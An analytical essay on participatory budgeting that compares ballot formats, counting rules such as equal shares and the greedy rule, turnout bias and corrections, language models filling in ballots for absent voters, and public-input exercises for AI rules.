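The approval ballot identifies her top three projects but not their order. It also doesn't show that she would like project 7 but hardly cares about project 5. The ranking shows the order but not the size of the gaps, so a rule that needs numbers has to assume them. Borda counting treats the step from project 4 to project 2 as equal to the step from project 2 to project 1, although the first is twice as large. The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. On the Stanford platform, voters rank projects by value for money, which would put project 1 first and project 4 third.

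The knapsack ballot doesn't record strength of support either. It shows the best set she could buy, projects 2 and 4, which leaves 300, too little for any other project. Project 1, her third choice, is left off because it doesn't fit in the budget, so it looks the same on the ballot as her last choice.

Cumulative and quadratic ballots keep all the proportions between the voter's benefits if she fills them in well, but that is harder with the quadratic ballot, where the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent. If she divided her tokens as she would divide points, with 35 on project 4 and 5 on project 5, she would buy 5.9 and 2.2 votes, so a benefit seven times as large would get less than three times the votes.

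### Three meanings of "weighting"

Voters can show how much each option matters to them by giving options different numbers of points. Two other kinds of weighting do not reflect the voter's view. An organiser can give some voters more votes than others, and a counting rule that uses cost utility weights each approval by the project's cost. In the sample, an approval of project 4 then counts for 1,400 and an approval of project 1 for 600.

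People often confuse two voting methods in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that run their votes on a blockchain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that DAOs mainly weight voters by how many tokens they hold, and describes quadratic voting as voting power in proportion to the square root of those tokens. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) calls that square-root voting and keeps the name quadratic voting for ballots on which people put several votes on the proposals they care about most. Under square-root voting, a member with 100 tokens has ten votes. With a quadratic ballot, the same member could buy ten votes for one option or five votes for each of four. Square-root voting limits the power of large holders but does not record how strongly members support an option.

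### Do ten points mean the same from everyone?

Suppose another resident of Wieliczka would get ten times as much benefit from every project as voter 1. Both have 100 points, so their cumulative and quadratic ballots would be identical. Points show how a person's priorities compare, not how much the result matters to that person. A scoring ballot has no fixed total, but it doesn't solve the problem, because people use scales differently. Voter 1 could have written 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 instead of 10, 7, 6, 4 and 1 without feeling any differently.

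Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues (2025), in *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting*, show how much benefit can be lost this way. A city can afford only one of two projects, $a$ and $b$. Half the voters would get a benefit of 1 from $a$ and nothing from $b$. The other half would get nothing from $a$ and $X$ from $b$. Each half supports the project that benefits it, so the ballots are evenly split however large $X$ is. If $X$ is very large, a rule that breaks the tie in favour of $a$ loses almost all the available benefit. The same example produces this loss under every widely studied budget ballot.

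Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that every voter's benefits add up to the same total. Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, make that assumption and see it as a way of enforcing one person, one vote. Bedaywi and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. If most of the projects on a ballot would help poorer residents more, those residents have more at stake, and equal totals hide that difference. It is therefore easier to defend equal totals as a rule for giving voters equal power than as a description of how much each voter stands to benefit.

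Bedaywi and colleagues suggest that voters might supply the missing information themselves by considering other people. In their model, a voter values a project at

$$v_i(a)=(1-\gamma_i)\,u_i(a)+\gamma_i\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_j u_j(a),$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the voter's own benefit and $\gamma_i$ is the weight they give to the average benefit for everyone. In the example, a supporter of $a$ switches to $b$ once $X$ exceeds $2/\gamma_i-1$. Someone with a $\gamma_i$ of 0.2 would switch when $X$ passes 9. A plain ranking would then reflect strength of feeling without any numbers, but only if voters know roughly how much others stand to gain. There is some evidence that discussion before a vote encourages this attitude, though nobody can count on it. Even with such voters, the worst-case loss under the usual ballots grows in proportion to the number of projects, unless the rule picks winners partly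 at random. Asking people to rank ready-made bundles of projects does better.

This problem doesn't arise when everyone's benefit is measured in the same unit. In *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (Rosenfeld and Talmon, 2021), students played the manager of a shopping mall who knew how much revenue each project would bring to each of five shops. Nobody has figures like that for how much each person would benefit from a park or from a principle in an AI constitution.

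### When points become approvals

Whether these difficulties matter depends on how much the points change the result. Faliszewski and colleagues tested this with real ballots from four Polish cities where voters give points. They turned every positive number of points into an approval, counted both versions with the same rule, and calculated how much of the original spending stayed on the same projects:

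$$\frac{\text{cost}(W_{\text{approval}}\cap W_{\text{points}})}{\text{cost}(W_{\text{points}})}.$$

| City | Equal shares, one pool | Greedy, separate districts | Greedy, one pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Częstochowa | 80% | 35% | 39% |
| Gdańsk | 87% | 26% | 39% |
| Katowice | 83% | 56% | 42% |
| Kraków | 78% | 52% | 41% |

Under equal shares, 78 to 87% of spending stayed on the same projects, compared with 26 to 56% under the greedy rule. A city that changed its ballot from points to ticks would see its list of funded projects change modestly under equal shares and substantially under the greedy rule.

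A small example suggests why. One hundred voters have ten points each and share a budget of 1,000. Forty of them give all their points to project A, which costs 400. The other 60 give six points to B and four to C, which cost 500 each. A gets 400 points, B gets 360 and C gets 240, so the greedy rule funds A and B. If the rule counts approvals instead, B and C get 60 each and A gets 40, so it funds B and C. Equal shares funds A and B in both cases (if B wins its tie with C). The strength of each group's support matters less under equal shares because each group has its own money. The 40 voters have just enough for A, and the other 60 can pay for only one of their two projects.

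The test is limited because the researchers converted existing ballots instead of having voters fill in new ones. A Kraków resident who had to choose exactly three projects might have approved ten if the city had allowed it.

For *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) collected separate ballots in each format. They recruited about 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave each a random address in an imaginary city, and had them vote on 10 or 20 projects taken from real elections. About 75 people voted in each combination of four elections and six formats. The researchers repeatedly drew 40 ballots from each group and counted them. Under equal shares, nearly every project either always won or never won, whatever the format. Under the greedy rule, the winners often depended on the format.

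Part of that gap probably comes from the study's setup. Its version of equal shares compared projects by benefit per unit of cost, while its greedy rule used benefit alone. Project costs are the same in every ballot format, so the results of a rule that relies heavily on them will change less between formats. Both rules in the Polish test used cost utility, so it avoids this problem and is better evidence that the rule may matter more than the format.

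However, a rule can be stable without being accurate. A rule that ignored the ballots completely would keep 100% of its spending on the same projects. If strength of support should affect the result, a rule that hardly responds to it wastes information that voters provided. But if the numbers voters give are unreliable, this stability lets a city use the simplest ballot with little change in which projects get funded.

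### How formats change what people propose and choose

The format also affects which projects reach the ballot. The comparison with Warsaw suggests that Wrocław's limit of one local and one citywide vote discourages small proposals, plausibly because few people would use their only vote on a bench. But the two cities differ in other ways too.

Zabrze also gives each voter only one local vote, which may have contributed as much as the counting rule to the absurd result in its district of Helenka. The sports facilities had 403 votes and the plant sculpture 11, and nobody could vote for both. If the 11 had also approved the sports facilities, all 414 voters could have paid the full 310,000 złoty, and equal shares with cost utility would have funded the facilities.

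The Stanford data offer a closer comparison, because the same people filled in two ballots for the same projects. Gelauff and Goel compared the average cost of the projects each person chose in 17 votes with both approval and knapsack ballots. It was significantly higher on the approval ballot in 13 votes and significantly lower in two. The average difference was 4% of the budget. People's single most expensive choice showed no consistent pattern. The knapsack average is probably lower because voters pick their favourites and then spend the little money left on something cheap.

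Some of this is arithmetic and involves no change in voters' preferences. Gelauff and Goel derived two ballots from each ranking in 31 votes. The approval ballot took the top four projects, and the knapsack ballot went down the list and added whatever still fit the budget. The approval version was again more expensive on average, by 1.6% of the budget. In eight votes where people had also filled in a real knapsack ballot, their choices were cheaper still, by 2% of the budget. Seeing how much money is left seems to make people more careful, mainly with the smaller items.

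The number of approvals allowed also affects the result. Gelauff and Goel divided the budget once by counting only each voter's top project and again by counting the top five. The two divisions had a similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical. Different versions of Borda counting gave results much more similar to each other.

These differences also affect which projects win. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) reports that in four American votes, the average winning project cost about 30% less with knapsack ballots than with approval ballots. In Boston, the average fell from 27% of the budget to 18%. The knapsack winners also matched voters' choices between pairs of projects more closely. But voters were asked which project in each pair gave more benefit per dollar, which favours cheap projects, so the comparison isn't neutral.

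### Effort and accuracy

Benadè and colleagues ran the first large experiment on how well people handle the different ballot formats. More than 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose among ten items, such as water, a map and a pistol, with a limit on what they could carry. Approving up to five items took 45 seconds on average. Ranking the items or choosing items up to the carrying limit took about 70 seconds, dividing 100 points among them took 96 seconds, and ranking them by value for money took nearly three minutes.

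The researchers also checked whether people's ballots matched the points they gave the same items. More than half of the approval ballots and more than a third of the knapsack ballots matched exactly. Rankings did poorly, but the test is stricter for them, since one swapped pair among ten items counts as a failure.

Approvals also lost surprisingly little information. For each format, the researchers chose the set of items with the smallest worst-case loss, given the ballots, then measured its value using other participants' points. The set chosen from approvals came within 0.5% of the best possible total, while the set chosen from rankings fell 8% short.

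That result comes from a group that largely agreed. Water averaged 29 points out of 100 and sunglasses about two. When most people want the same things, the most popular items are also the ones people want most strongly, so ticks are enough. Ticks would face a much harder test in a city where 50 residents urgently need a ramp and 500 would mildly enjoy a fountain.

In the 2023 experiment by Fairstein and colleagues, approvals were again the quickest and easiest format. People who had distributed points were the most likely to get simple questions wrong about the vote they had just cast. Threshold approval asks voters to tick everything they would give at least a certain number of points. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, by Benade, Nath and colleagues, had found it the best of four formats in theory, but it did not stand out in either experiment.

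People rated approval ballots as the least expressive in the 2018 experiment but among the most expressive in the 2023 one. This may be because everyone who gave a rating in 2018 also distributed points at some stage, so many of them could compare approvals with a more detailed ballot.

The evidence about effort is less clear on real ballots. Gelauff and Goel found that the abandonment rate was about four percentage points higher in votes with knapsack ballots. But when the platform randomly assigned a second ballot, used only for research, fewer people abandoned the knapsack version than the ranking version.

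### Voting tokens for AI behaviour

Inclusive.AI used this kind of ballot for questions about AI. It was one of ten projects that OpenAI funded to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it let people spread voting tokens across several statements, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Participants discussed a question with a chatbot, then with each other, and then voted.

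*Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, describes the team's first experiments, which involved people with disabilities and people from the Global South. The University of Illinois' project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, lists 235 users. Participants considered how varied the people in AI-generated images should be when a prompt just says "CEO" or "nurse". The researchers randomly varied the voting method (quadratic or "ranked") and whether everyone had the same number of tokens or 20% of people held 80% of them. Different combinations produced different winners, and participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic.

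In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) later used the same design with 114 Americans. They showed participants an AI model's account of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate and had them vote on four ways to change the model. The table shows the average share of tokens participants gave each option.

| Voting method and tokens | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
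|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influences outcomes, but the four options rank in the same order in every row. Each group had 30 people or fewer, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The averages also count every participant equally, so they don't show the extra power of those who held most of the tokens.

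The effects on how people saw the process were clearer. Participants with equal tokens rated the vote higher for political equality, and quadratic voting with equal tokens increased their trust in the decision. Satisfaction was similar across conditions, at about four out of five, and was highest for quadratic voting with unequal tokens. Some participants doubted that their votes would change any model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, nobody has yet used this kind of community governance for AI alignment.

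OpenAI reported in its summary of the project that people see methods as fairer when they show strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say. The American experiment supports the claim about equal say better than the claim about strength, because it mainly tested the weight given to voters. Its "weighted" voting also had people divide tokens among options, so both methods recorded strength of feeling, and no group used plain approvals.

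### Should AI developers measure intensity?

The best argument for recording strength of support is that some decisions matter a great deal to a few people and very little to everyone else. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues mention an AI service that describes pictures for blind people, which caused an outcry when it would not describe images containing human faces. Suppose 90 sighted people slightly prefer that restriction, for privacy, and 10 blind people strongly oppose it. If each person just ticks the option they prefer, the restriction wins by 90 to 10. On a scale from −10 to 10, like the one in OpenAI's CoVal, the 90 might each give it 1 and the 10 might each give it −10. The total is then −10, so the restriction fails.

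That seems the better result, but a small change in the ratings could reverse it. If the 90 had written 2 instead of 1, the total would be 80 and the restriction would pass. No one could tell from the data whether they cared twice as much or just used the scale differently. Some might also exaggerate on purpose. Ratings take longer than ticks, which is a serious drawback when a developer wants opinions on hundreds of statements.

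The budget evidence suggests that how much this matters depends on how a developer combines ratings. Averaging adds up everyone's numbers, much as the greedy rule does, and greedy results changed a lot when points became approvals. A developer who already has ratings can repeat the Polish test with little extra work by replacing every positive rating with a tick and checking whether the same statements win. If different statements win, the result depends on numbers that may not be comparable between people, and the developer needs a reason to trust them. Otherwise, the next survey can use ticks.

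A fixed number of points is probably a safer way to record intensity than a free scale, because the 90 could double their support for the restriction only by taking points away from something else they wanted. The points still can't show who has more at stake overall.

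## Who votes and who is missing

In most budget votes, the great majority of residents don't take part, so even a detailed ballot doesn't record their preferences. Whether their absence changes what a city funds depends on how they differ from the people who vote.

Turnout is low when only a small share of eligible people vote, and unrepresentative when voters differ from the eligible population, for example in age or income. Turnout bias is the difference between the result that voters produce and the one that the whole eligible population would produce. Low turnout does not prove turnout bias, but people may treat it as proof because turnout is easy to measure and turnout bias is very hard to measure.

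### Low turnout without a biased result

Suppose a town of 10,000 eligible residents can afford either a playground, which 6,000 of them want, or road repairs, which 4,000 want. Half the residents are over 50.

| Who votes | Playground | Repairs | Turnout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,000 | 4,000 | 100% | Playground |
| 5% of each side | 300 | 200 | 5% | Playground |
| 15% of over-50s and 5% of the rest, if both age groups have the same views | 600 | 400 | 10% | Playground |
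| 5% of playground supporters, 10% of repair supporters | 300 | 400 | 7% | Repairs |
| 60% of playground supporters, 95% of repair supporters | 3,600 | 3,800 | 74% | Repairs |

In the third row, people over 50 cast three quarters of the ballots, but the playground still wins because preferences don't depend on age. In the last row, turnout is very high and the less popular project wins.

More generally, suppose a share $p$ of residents supports a project, and turnout is $t$ among its supporters and $u$ among everyone else. Its share of the ballots is

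$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,u}.$$

A project with majority support loses when $u/t$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who support it, $t$ is the turnout rate among supporters, and $u$ is the turnout rate on the other side. With 60% support, the project loses if the other side votes at more than 1.5 times the supporters' rate, while with 52% support, 1.09 times is enough.

Low turnout does cause one problem by itself, which is that chance can change the result. If a random 500 of the 10,000 residents vote, a project with 60% support among all residents is almost certain to win, but one with 51% support loses about one time in three.

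### How many people vote

In Aarau's 2023 vote, which was open to immigrants and older teenagers, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people (12%) took part, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025). That turnout is high for a budget vote. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) cites an average of 2.6% across 39 votes in North America, and Fairstein and colleagues mention a German case with 0.1%.

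New York's citywide vote, The People's Money, is open to everyone aged 11 or over, whatever their immigration status. In 2026, 134,418 people voted, in a city of more than eight million. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Winning Ideas* (2026) reports that 122,380 of them used a paper ballot in person and 12,038 voted online. To gather paper ballots, the city's 81 community partners hosted ballot boxes and canvassed neighbourhoods, and city staff collected votes at events such as the Queens Pride Parade, according to the Commission's *Voting* (2026).

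### Who the voters are

When a city fills in Pabulib's optional fields for age and sex, researchers can compare its voters with census figures. Warsaw's 2026 citywide record in Pabulib covers 61,668 ballots and includes ages. Stolicki and colleagues also included a field for the method of voting (paper, internet or mail). The standard fields don't cover income, ethnicity or whether voters rent their homes, so evidence on those comes mostly from surveys.

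The surveys don't all agree. DNAinfo (2013) reported that in New York's early district votes, more than 60% of voters were women, a third were people of colour, and almost a quarter had household incomes below $35,000. More than 600 of these voters could not vote in general elections because of their age, citizenship or criminal record.

People who propose projects may differ from people who vote. SomerStat's *Somerville Participatory Budgeting Participant Demographics* (2025) compares the 416 people who submitted ideas in Somerville, Massachusetts, with the city's population. Homeowners made up 54% of submitters but 36% of residents, and Hispanic people made up 3% of submitters but 11% of residents. But renters submitted an average of 2.0 ideas each and homeowners 1.4, so renters probably submitted more ideas in total.

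The usual alternative to a budget vote is speaking at a council meeting. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, matched speakers in 115 Californian cities to voter records and found that they were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than registered voters. When cities stopped letting people speak remotely, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers changed little, except perhaps in age. A budget vote with unrepresentative turnout may therefore still involve a wider range of people than council meetings do.

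### When different voters want the same things

The best evidence on whether such differences change the result comes from the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. About 1.3 million people, or 15% of the voting-age population, took part in its 2014 budget vote, a fifth of them online. *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* compares online and offline voters, using exit polls in the state capital to learn who they were and official statewide counts to learn what they chose.

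The online voters were younger, more often male and much better educated. Someone with a postgraduate degree was 39 percentage points more likely to vote online than someone with no formal education. About 69% of online voters said they wouldn't have voted otherwise, and Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Effects of the Internet on Participation* that the online option raised total turnout by 8.2%. The offline voters seem to have been slightly poorer than people who didn't vote at all, though this comes from a phone survey that few people answered.

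Yet online and offline voters wanted much the same things. Across 440 proposals, a proposal's share of the offline vote explained 84% of the variation in its share of the online vote. Online voters supported proposals to redistribute money to poorer people no less than offline voters did, although only about a tenth of the proposals were clearly of this kind.

Several things could explain why different groups voted similarly. Most proposals were for things like hospitals and police equipment, which don't divide people along the usual political lines. Public meetings had already chosen the options and may have removed the most divisive ones. The best-supported explanation is that many voters knew little about the proposals. Those near the top of the ballot and those with longer descriptions got slightly more votes. If people choose partly by position on the page, young graduates and older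 people without degrees will make similar choices even if their needs differ.

The comparison also covers only two kinds of voter, leaving out the 85% of people of voting age who didn't vote. In another phone survey, 78% of non-voters said they hadn't known about the vote. Non-voters might have chosen the same projects, but we can't confirm that from the official counts.

### Austin's surge of responses

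In May 2020, Austin, Texas, asked residents online how they would change the city's budget. Gelauff and Goel helped design the exercise. Respondents could move money between 11 services in steps of $250,000. They couldn't cut any service by more than 5%, and their total budget had to match the city's.

On 25 May, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Daily responses in Austin rose as much as a hundredfold. The table compares the responses before and during the surge.

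| | 1–29 May | 29 May–6 June | City population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cut the police budget | 43% | 93% | unknown |
| Aged 18–24 | 3% | 30% | 11% |
| Rent their home | 36% | 66% | 50% |
| Household income under $35,000 | 12% | 23% | 23% |

The shift could have occurred because Austin residents changed their minds within days or because different residents responded. To test the second explanation, the researchers reweighted the responses to match the city's population by age, home ownership, or race and ethnicity, but the shift remained. A year later, when the respondents again resembled those from early May 2020, 33% wanted a significant cut to the police budget, compared with 12% before the surge. In a follow-up survey of about 200 people, 40% said they wanted a smaller police force than they had a year or two earlier, and 25% wanted a larger one. Gelauff and Goel conclude that opinion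 did change.

Opinion probably did change after the protests, but reweighting can't show how much of the jump in support for cutting the police budget came from that change. Suppose young renters are evenly split over the budget, and after the protests 10% of those who want a cut respond but only 1% of the others do. Then 91% of the responses from young renters favour a cut. Giving young renters less weight reduces their effect on the total but doesn't correct the 91%, because young renters on both sides get the same weight.

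If nobody in Austin had changed their mind, the response rate among people who wanted a cut would have had to grow about 18 times as much as everyone else's to raise support from 43% to 93%. That difference is big but not absurd during mass protests about the police. In 2021, support for a cut was 45%. The question and the police budget had both changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that mobilisation explains a good part of the 93%. Gelauff and Goel also think people who wanted a substantial cut were much more likely to take part in 2020 than in 2021.

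The surge changed the combined result too. The researchers used a rule that finds something like the median of the submitted budgets. The rule returned the city's own budget unchanged for the responses from before the surge, but cut police spending by 3%, or $13 million, for the later ones. The city then announced a cut of $11 million.

Such a sudden shift is unusual. In 14 ordinary budget votes, the researchers grouped voters by their choices and tracked when each group voted. The mix of opinions stayed fairly steady from the first ballots to the last. An organiser could run the same check during a consultation, but a sudden change might result from successful outreach, organised tampering or a real change of opinion.

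### How each rule copes with missing ballots

Fairstein and colleagues tested how much results change when some ballots are missing by drawing random samples of 10 to 40 ballots from groups of about 58 paid participants. Under equal shares, a quarter to a half of the voters usually produced the same list of projects as the full group. The greedy rule was less stable, although with knapsack ballots it was nearly as stable as equal shares in two of the four elections.

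Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) report in *Generative AI voting* that in Aarau, equal shares keeps 84% of the winning projects when 80% of the voters are missing. They warn against reading too much into this, because equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support and keep winning under almost any change in who votes. When they compared the same number of winners under each rule, equal shares was still more stable than the greedy rule, but by much less.

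*Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) added random noise to the ballots of 460 real votes and measured how much noise it took to give the result a 50% chance of changing. Most results were very robust under every rule, but small changes that don't affect the greedy rule can affect equal shares. A greedy result stays the same as long as the projects stay in the same order. Under equal shares, one more approval can change how much each supporter pays for a project, and so what they can afford later. The measure counts any change to the list of winners, however small, so a rule can score badly and still keep most of its winners.

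None of these tests measures turnout bias, which arises when one side votes at a lower rate than the other. Removing ballots at random is like the second row of the playground example, where both sides vote at the same rate. Fairstein and colleagues acknowledge that real abstention is unlikely to be random.

### Proportional to voters, not residents

Equal shares divides the budget among the people who vote, so it guarantees proportionality only to them. If half the members of a small group don't vote and everyone else does, the group's share of the budget falls by about half.

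A city can correct for this between districts. *How to deal with city districts?*, a guide for cities that are considering equal shares, suggests assigning each district money in proportion to its population, then dividing that money equally among the district's voters. If district $d$ has $N_d$ of the city's $N$ residents and $n_d$ of them vote, each of its voters starts with

$$b_i=\frac{N_d}{N}\cdot\frac{b}{n_d}.$$

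Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each and share a budget of 600,000. In the north 500 people vote, and in the south 1,000. Each district has five local projects that cost 100,000 each, and every voter votes for all the projects in their own district and no others.

| Rule | Share per northern voter | Share per southern voter | Northern projects | Southern projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
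| Greedy by votes | – | – | 1 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 400 | 400 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal shares, corrected for turnout | 600 | 300 | 3 | 3 |

The north fares better under equal shares than under the greedy rule, even without the correction. Adding the correction gives each district a share in line with its population.

Real turnout gaps can be wider than this. In Warsaw's 2022 vote, turnout ranged from 3.2% in one district to 10% in another, so equal shares without a correction for turnout would have given the second district about three times as much influence per resident. The main reason to correct for turnout is that people who don't vote still use the parks and pavements in their district.

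*How to deal with city districts?* gives two arguments against a correction: it breaks with one person, one vote, and it removes a reason for districts to encourage their residents to take part. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because any city that fixes district budgets in advance already gives voters unequal influence. New York's boroughs each fund a set number of ideas. In 2026, the funding was about $37 per voter in Brooklyn and $14 on Staten Island, which has much the same effect as giving voters different starting shares.

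A more serious problem is that a district's voters speak for the residents who don't vote. If most of the north's 500 voters are homeowners but most of its residents rent, the correction gives the homeowners more money to spend on what they want. Northern voters also get twice as much influence as southern ones over any project that serves the whole city. The correction makes most sense when people in the same district want broadly similar things, such as a safer junction. It does little for renters or young people who are missing from every district's vote.

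### Weights, quotas and random selection

A city could weight votes by age or income as well as by district. In the sample record from Wieliczka, five of the ten voters are under 40. If 70% of the town's residents were 40 or over, each older voter would count as 1.4 votes and each younger one as 0.6. Project 4 would still come first, with 5.2 votes. But project 1 would rise from 4 votes to 4.8 and project 5 would fall from 5 to 4.6, so the greedy-by-votes rule would fund projects 4 and 1 instead of 4 and 5.

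The new list may be better, but it relies on five people to represent 70% of the town. The city also has to link each voter's age to their ballot. Gelauff and Goel think reweighting would generally be unacceptable in an election, but can show decision-makers in a consultation what a more representative group might have chosen. As Austin showed, reweighting can't correct for who turns up within each group.

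To meet quotas, the organiser recruits people before the vote until the sample has the right number from each group, which avoids giving a few people very large weights. A city can do this for a panel but not for a public vote, where it can't turn residents away because their age group is full. Instead, cities try to reach groups that seldom vote. In Boston's first citywide budget vote, a coalition of grassroots organisations mobilised more than 1,300 of the 4,462 votes, according to its statement on the Center for Economic Democracy's website. Coalition members visited classrooms and English lessons and knocked on doors. Outreach on that scale can make a vote much more representative, but it also gives whoever does it some influence over the result, because they choose whom to contact.

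Random selection can also balance characteristics that nobody thought to measure, including opinions. It does this fully only if everyone accepts the invitation, which hardly ever happens, so organisers often combine it with quotas. New York uses random selection to decide who sets the ballot. According to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Annual Report* (2025), residents proposed 3,738 ideas for the 2025 vote, and 46 reached the ballots. In each borough, an assembly of 25 randomly selected and demographically representative volunteers chose the ideas. The assemblies hear from city agencies and, as Staten Islander (2026) reports, from community organisations. Everyone can then vote on the ideas the assemblies pick.

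Small panels can miss small groups. If 5% of a borough's residents share a concern, a random panel of 25 will include none of them about 28% of the time. But panel members have time to learn about the options, which many voters in Rio Grande do Sul evidently did not. Panels are therefore better suited to narrowing thousands of ideas to a short list than to making the final choice, where the number of people taking part matters more.

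### Language models as stand-ins for absent voters

One could also try to fill in ballots for people who didn't vote, instead of adjusting the ballots that exist. Majumdar and colleagues gave language models descriptions of real people, based on survey answers about their background, their politics and, in Aarau, their preferred kinds of project. Each model filled in a ballot for each person, and the researchers compared it with the person's actual ballot.

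The simulations covered more than 50,000 voters in 363 scenarios, but they were based on only a few real events. Each scenario combines a model, a ballot format, a counting rule and a level of detail about the voters. Three US national elections account for 21 scenarios and most of the simulated voters. Another 207 scenarios come from a survey in Aarau about five hypothetical projects, and 135 come from Aarau's real vote on 33 projects.

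The researchers scored each model's ballot by the share of the person's preferences between pairs of options that it matched. The average score was 84.5% for the two-option American elections, 28% for the Aarau survey and 5.7% for the real Aarau vote. A ballot that picked three of the 33 projects at random would score about 8.5% against a voter who also picked three. The models therefore seem to have predicted what individual Aarau residents wanted no better than chance.

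The combined results were much closer to the real ones. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the winners matched by about 70% on average, which was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. The advantage fell to 22.8% when the researchers compared the same number of winners. Majumdar and colleagues take this as evidence that fair voting rules are resilient to AI errors. But if the individual ballots were close to guesses, the rules may be resilient because they choose similar cheap projects almost regardless of what the ballots contain. Filling in the missing ballots at random and counting them under the same rules would test this.

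To see whether models could make up for low turnout, the researchers used 252 Aarau voters who had answered surveys before and after the vote. They removed some of those with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions, and then had models vote in their place. If $C_0$ is how closely the result without these people matches the full result, and $C_1$ is the match after the models vote for them, the recovery is

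$$\frac{C_1-C_0}{1-C_0}.$$

For example, if abstention lowers the match from 1 to 0.8 and the models' ballots raise it to 0.9, the ballots have recovered half of the loss. Under equal shares, the models recovered up to 50% more when the absentees were people with little interest in politics than when they were chosen at random. Averaged over the three groups, recovery was 7.5% higher under the two proportional rules than under the greedy rule, or 6.7% higher when the number of winners was the same.

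These absentees had actually voted and had answered two surveys, so they may have little in common with people who ignore a vote. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are also old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* gave models only the age, sex and education of the voters in 24 small elections. The models sometimes chose projects with as much total benefit as when they had the votes. But a model can do that by picking cheap projects that most people would like, without being able to predict what any particular voter wants.

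Better models would not remove the objection that abstaining can be a choice. Some people don't vote because they are content to let others decide, and some because they think the vote is a waste of money. Majumdar and colleagues agree that a model shouldn't vote for such people, and they don't advocate replacing human voters. They have in mind people who want to take part but face some barrier. But a city can't tell these two groups apart, because neither casts a ballot. It could ask people to authorise a model in advance, but anyone who answers enough questions for a model to vote on their behalf has already done about as much work as voting takes. And if many non-voters are like those in Rio Grande do Sul, who hadn't heard of the vote, the city could tell them about it instead.

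### Who takes part in AI exercises

Unlike a city, an AI developer has no electoral roll, so it has to decide whose views should count before it can ask who is missing. It could count its customers, the adults of one country, or everyone its system affects. The main exercises so far have made different choices.

| Exercise | Participants | Recruitment | Who could not take part |
|---|---|---|---|
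| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Matched to the population by age, gender, income and region | People outside the US; people who had never heard of generative AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | A third from the US | People who can't read English |
| Anthropic's survey of Claude users | 81,000 people in 159 countries | Users of the product | People who don't use Claude |

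The largest sample is not necessarily the most representative, because adding people reduces the effect of chance but not of bias. A survey of AI users, however large, will miss people who avoid AI because they distrust it.

Paid panels have a different gap, because they reach few people who are old, have little schooling or rarely go online. The participants whom Fairstein and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk had an average age of 35, and about 85% had attended college or were still enrolled. Quotas can correct the proportions, as they did for four characteristics in the 2023 exercise, but an older person who does online tasks for money may not be typical of older people. An invitation to help pick rules for a chatbot also probably appeals most to people who already have opinions about chatbots. The organisers also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, although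 AI systems will affect them too.

The counting rule in the 2023 exercise partly protected against uneven turnout because it ignored the size of the opinion groups. If one group had made up a tenth of the participants instead of a third, the scores would have stayed about the same, as long as the members who took part were typical of those who didn't. Under equal shares, the group would have lost most of its influence after the same drop in numbers. But the 2023 rule didn't protect people who were too few to form their own group.

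## Strategic behaviour by voters, proposers and organisers

A ballot may not show everything a voter wants. In the Wieliczka sample, voter 7 approves only project 5 and voter 8 only project 4. Each may care about a single project, or may like several and have left the others off to help a favourite, and the ballot would be the same in either case. Researchers can use a record to work out whether someone could have gained by voting differently, asking for a different sum or changing the list of projects, but they can rarely tell whether anyone acted strategically.

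### Rules that reward honesty

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result by filling in the ballot dishonestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings of three or more options, any of which can win. Every such rule either lets one voter dictate the result or can sometimes be manipulated by a dishonest ballot.

In the earlier example with 23 voters and three options, C wins under Borda counting with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Nine voters rank B first, C second and A third. If two of them move C to last place, C falls to 23, A rises to 22, and B wins. If all nine do it, their last choice, A, wins with 29 points.

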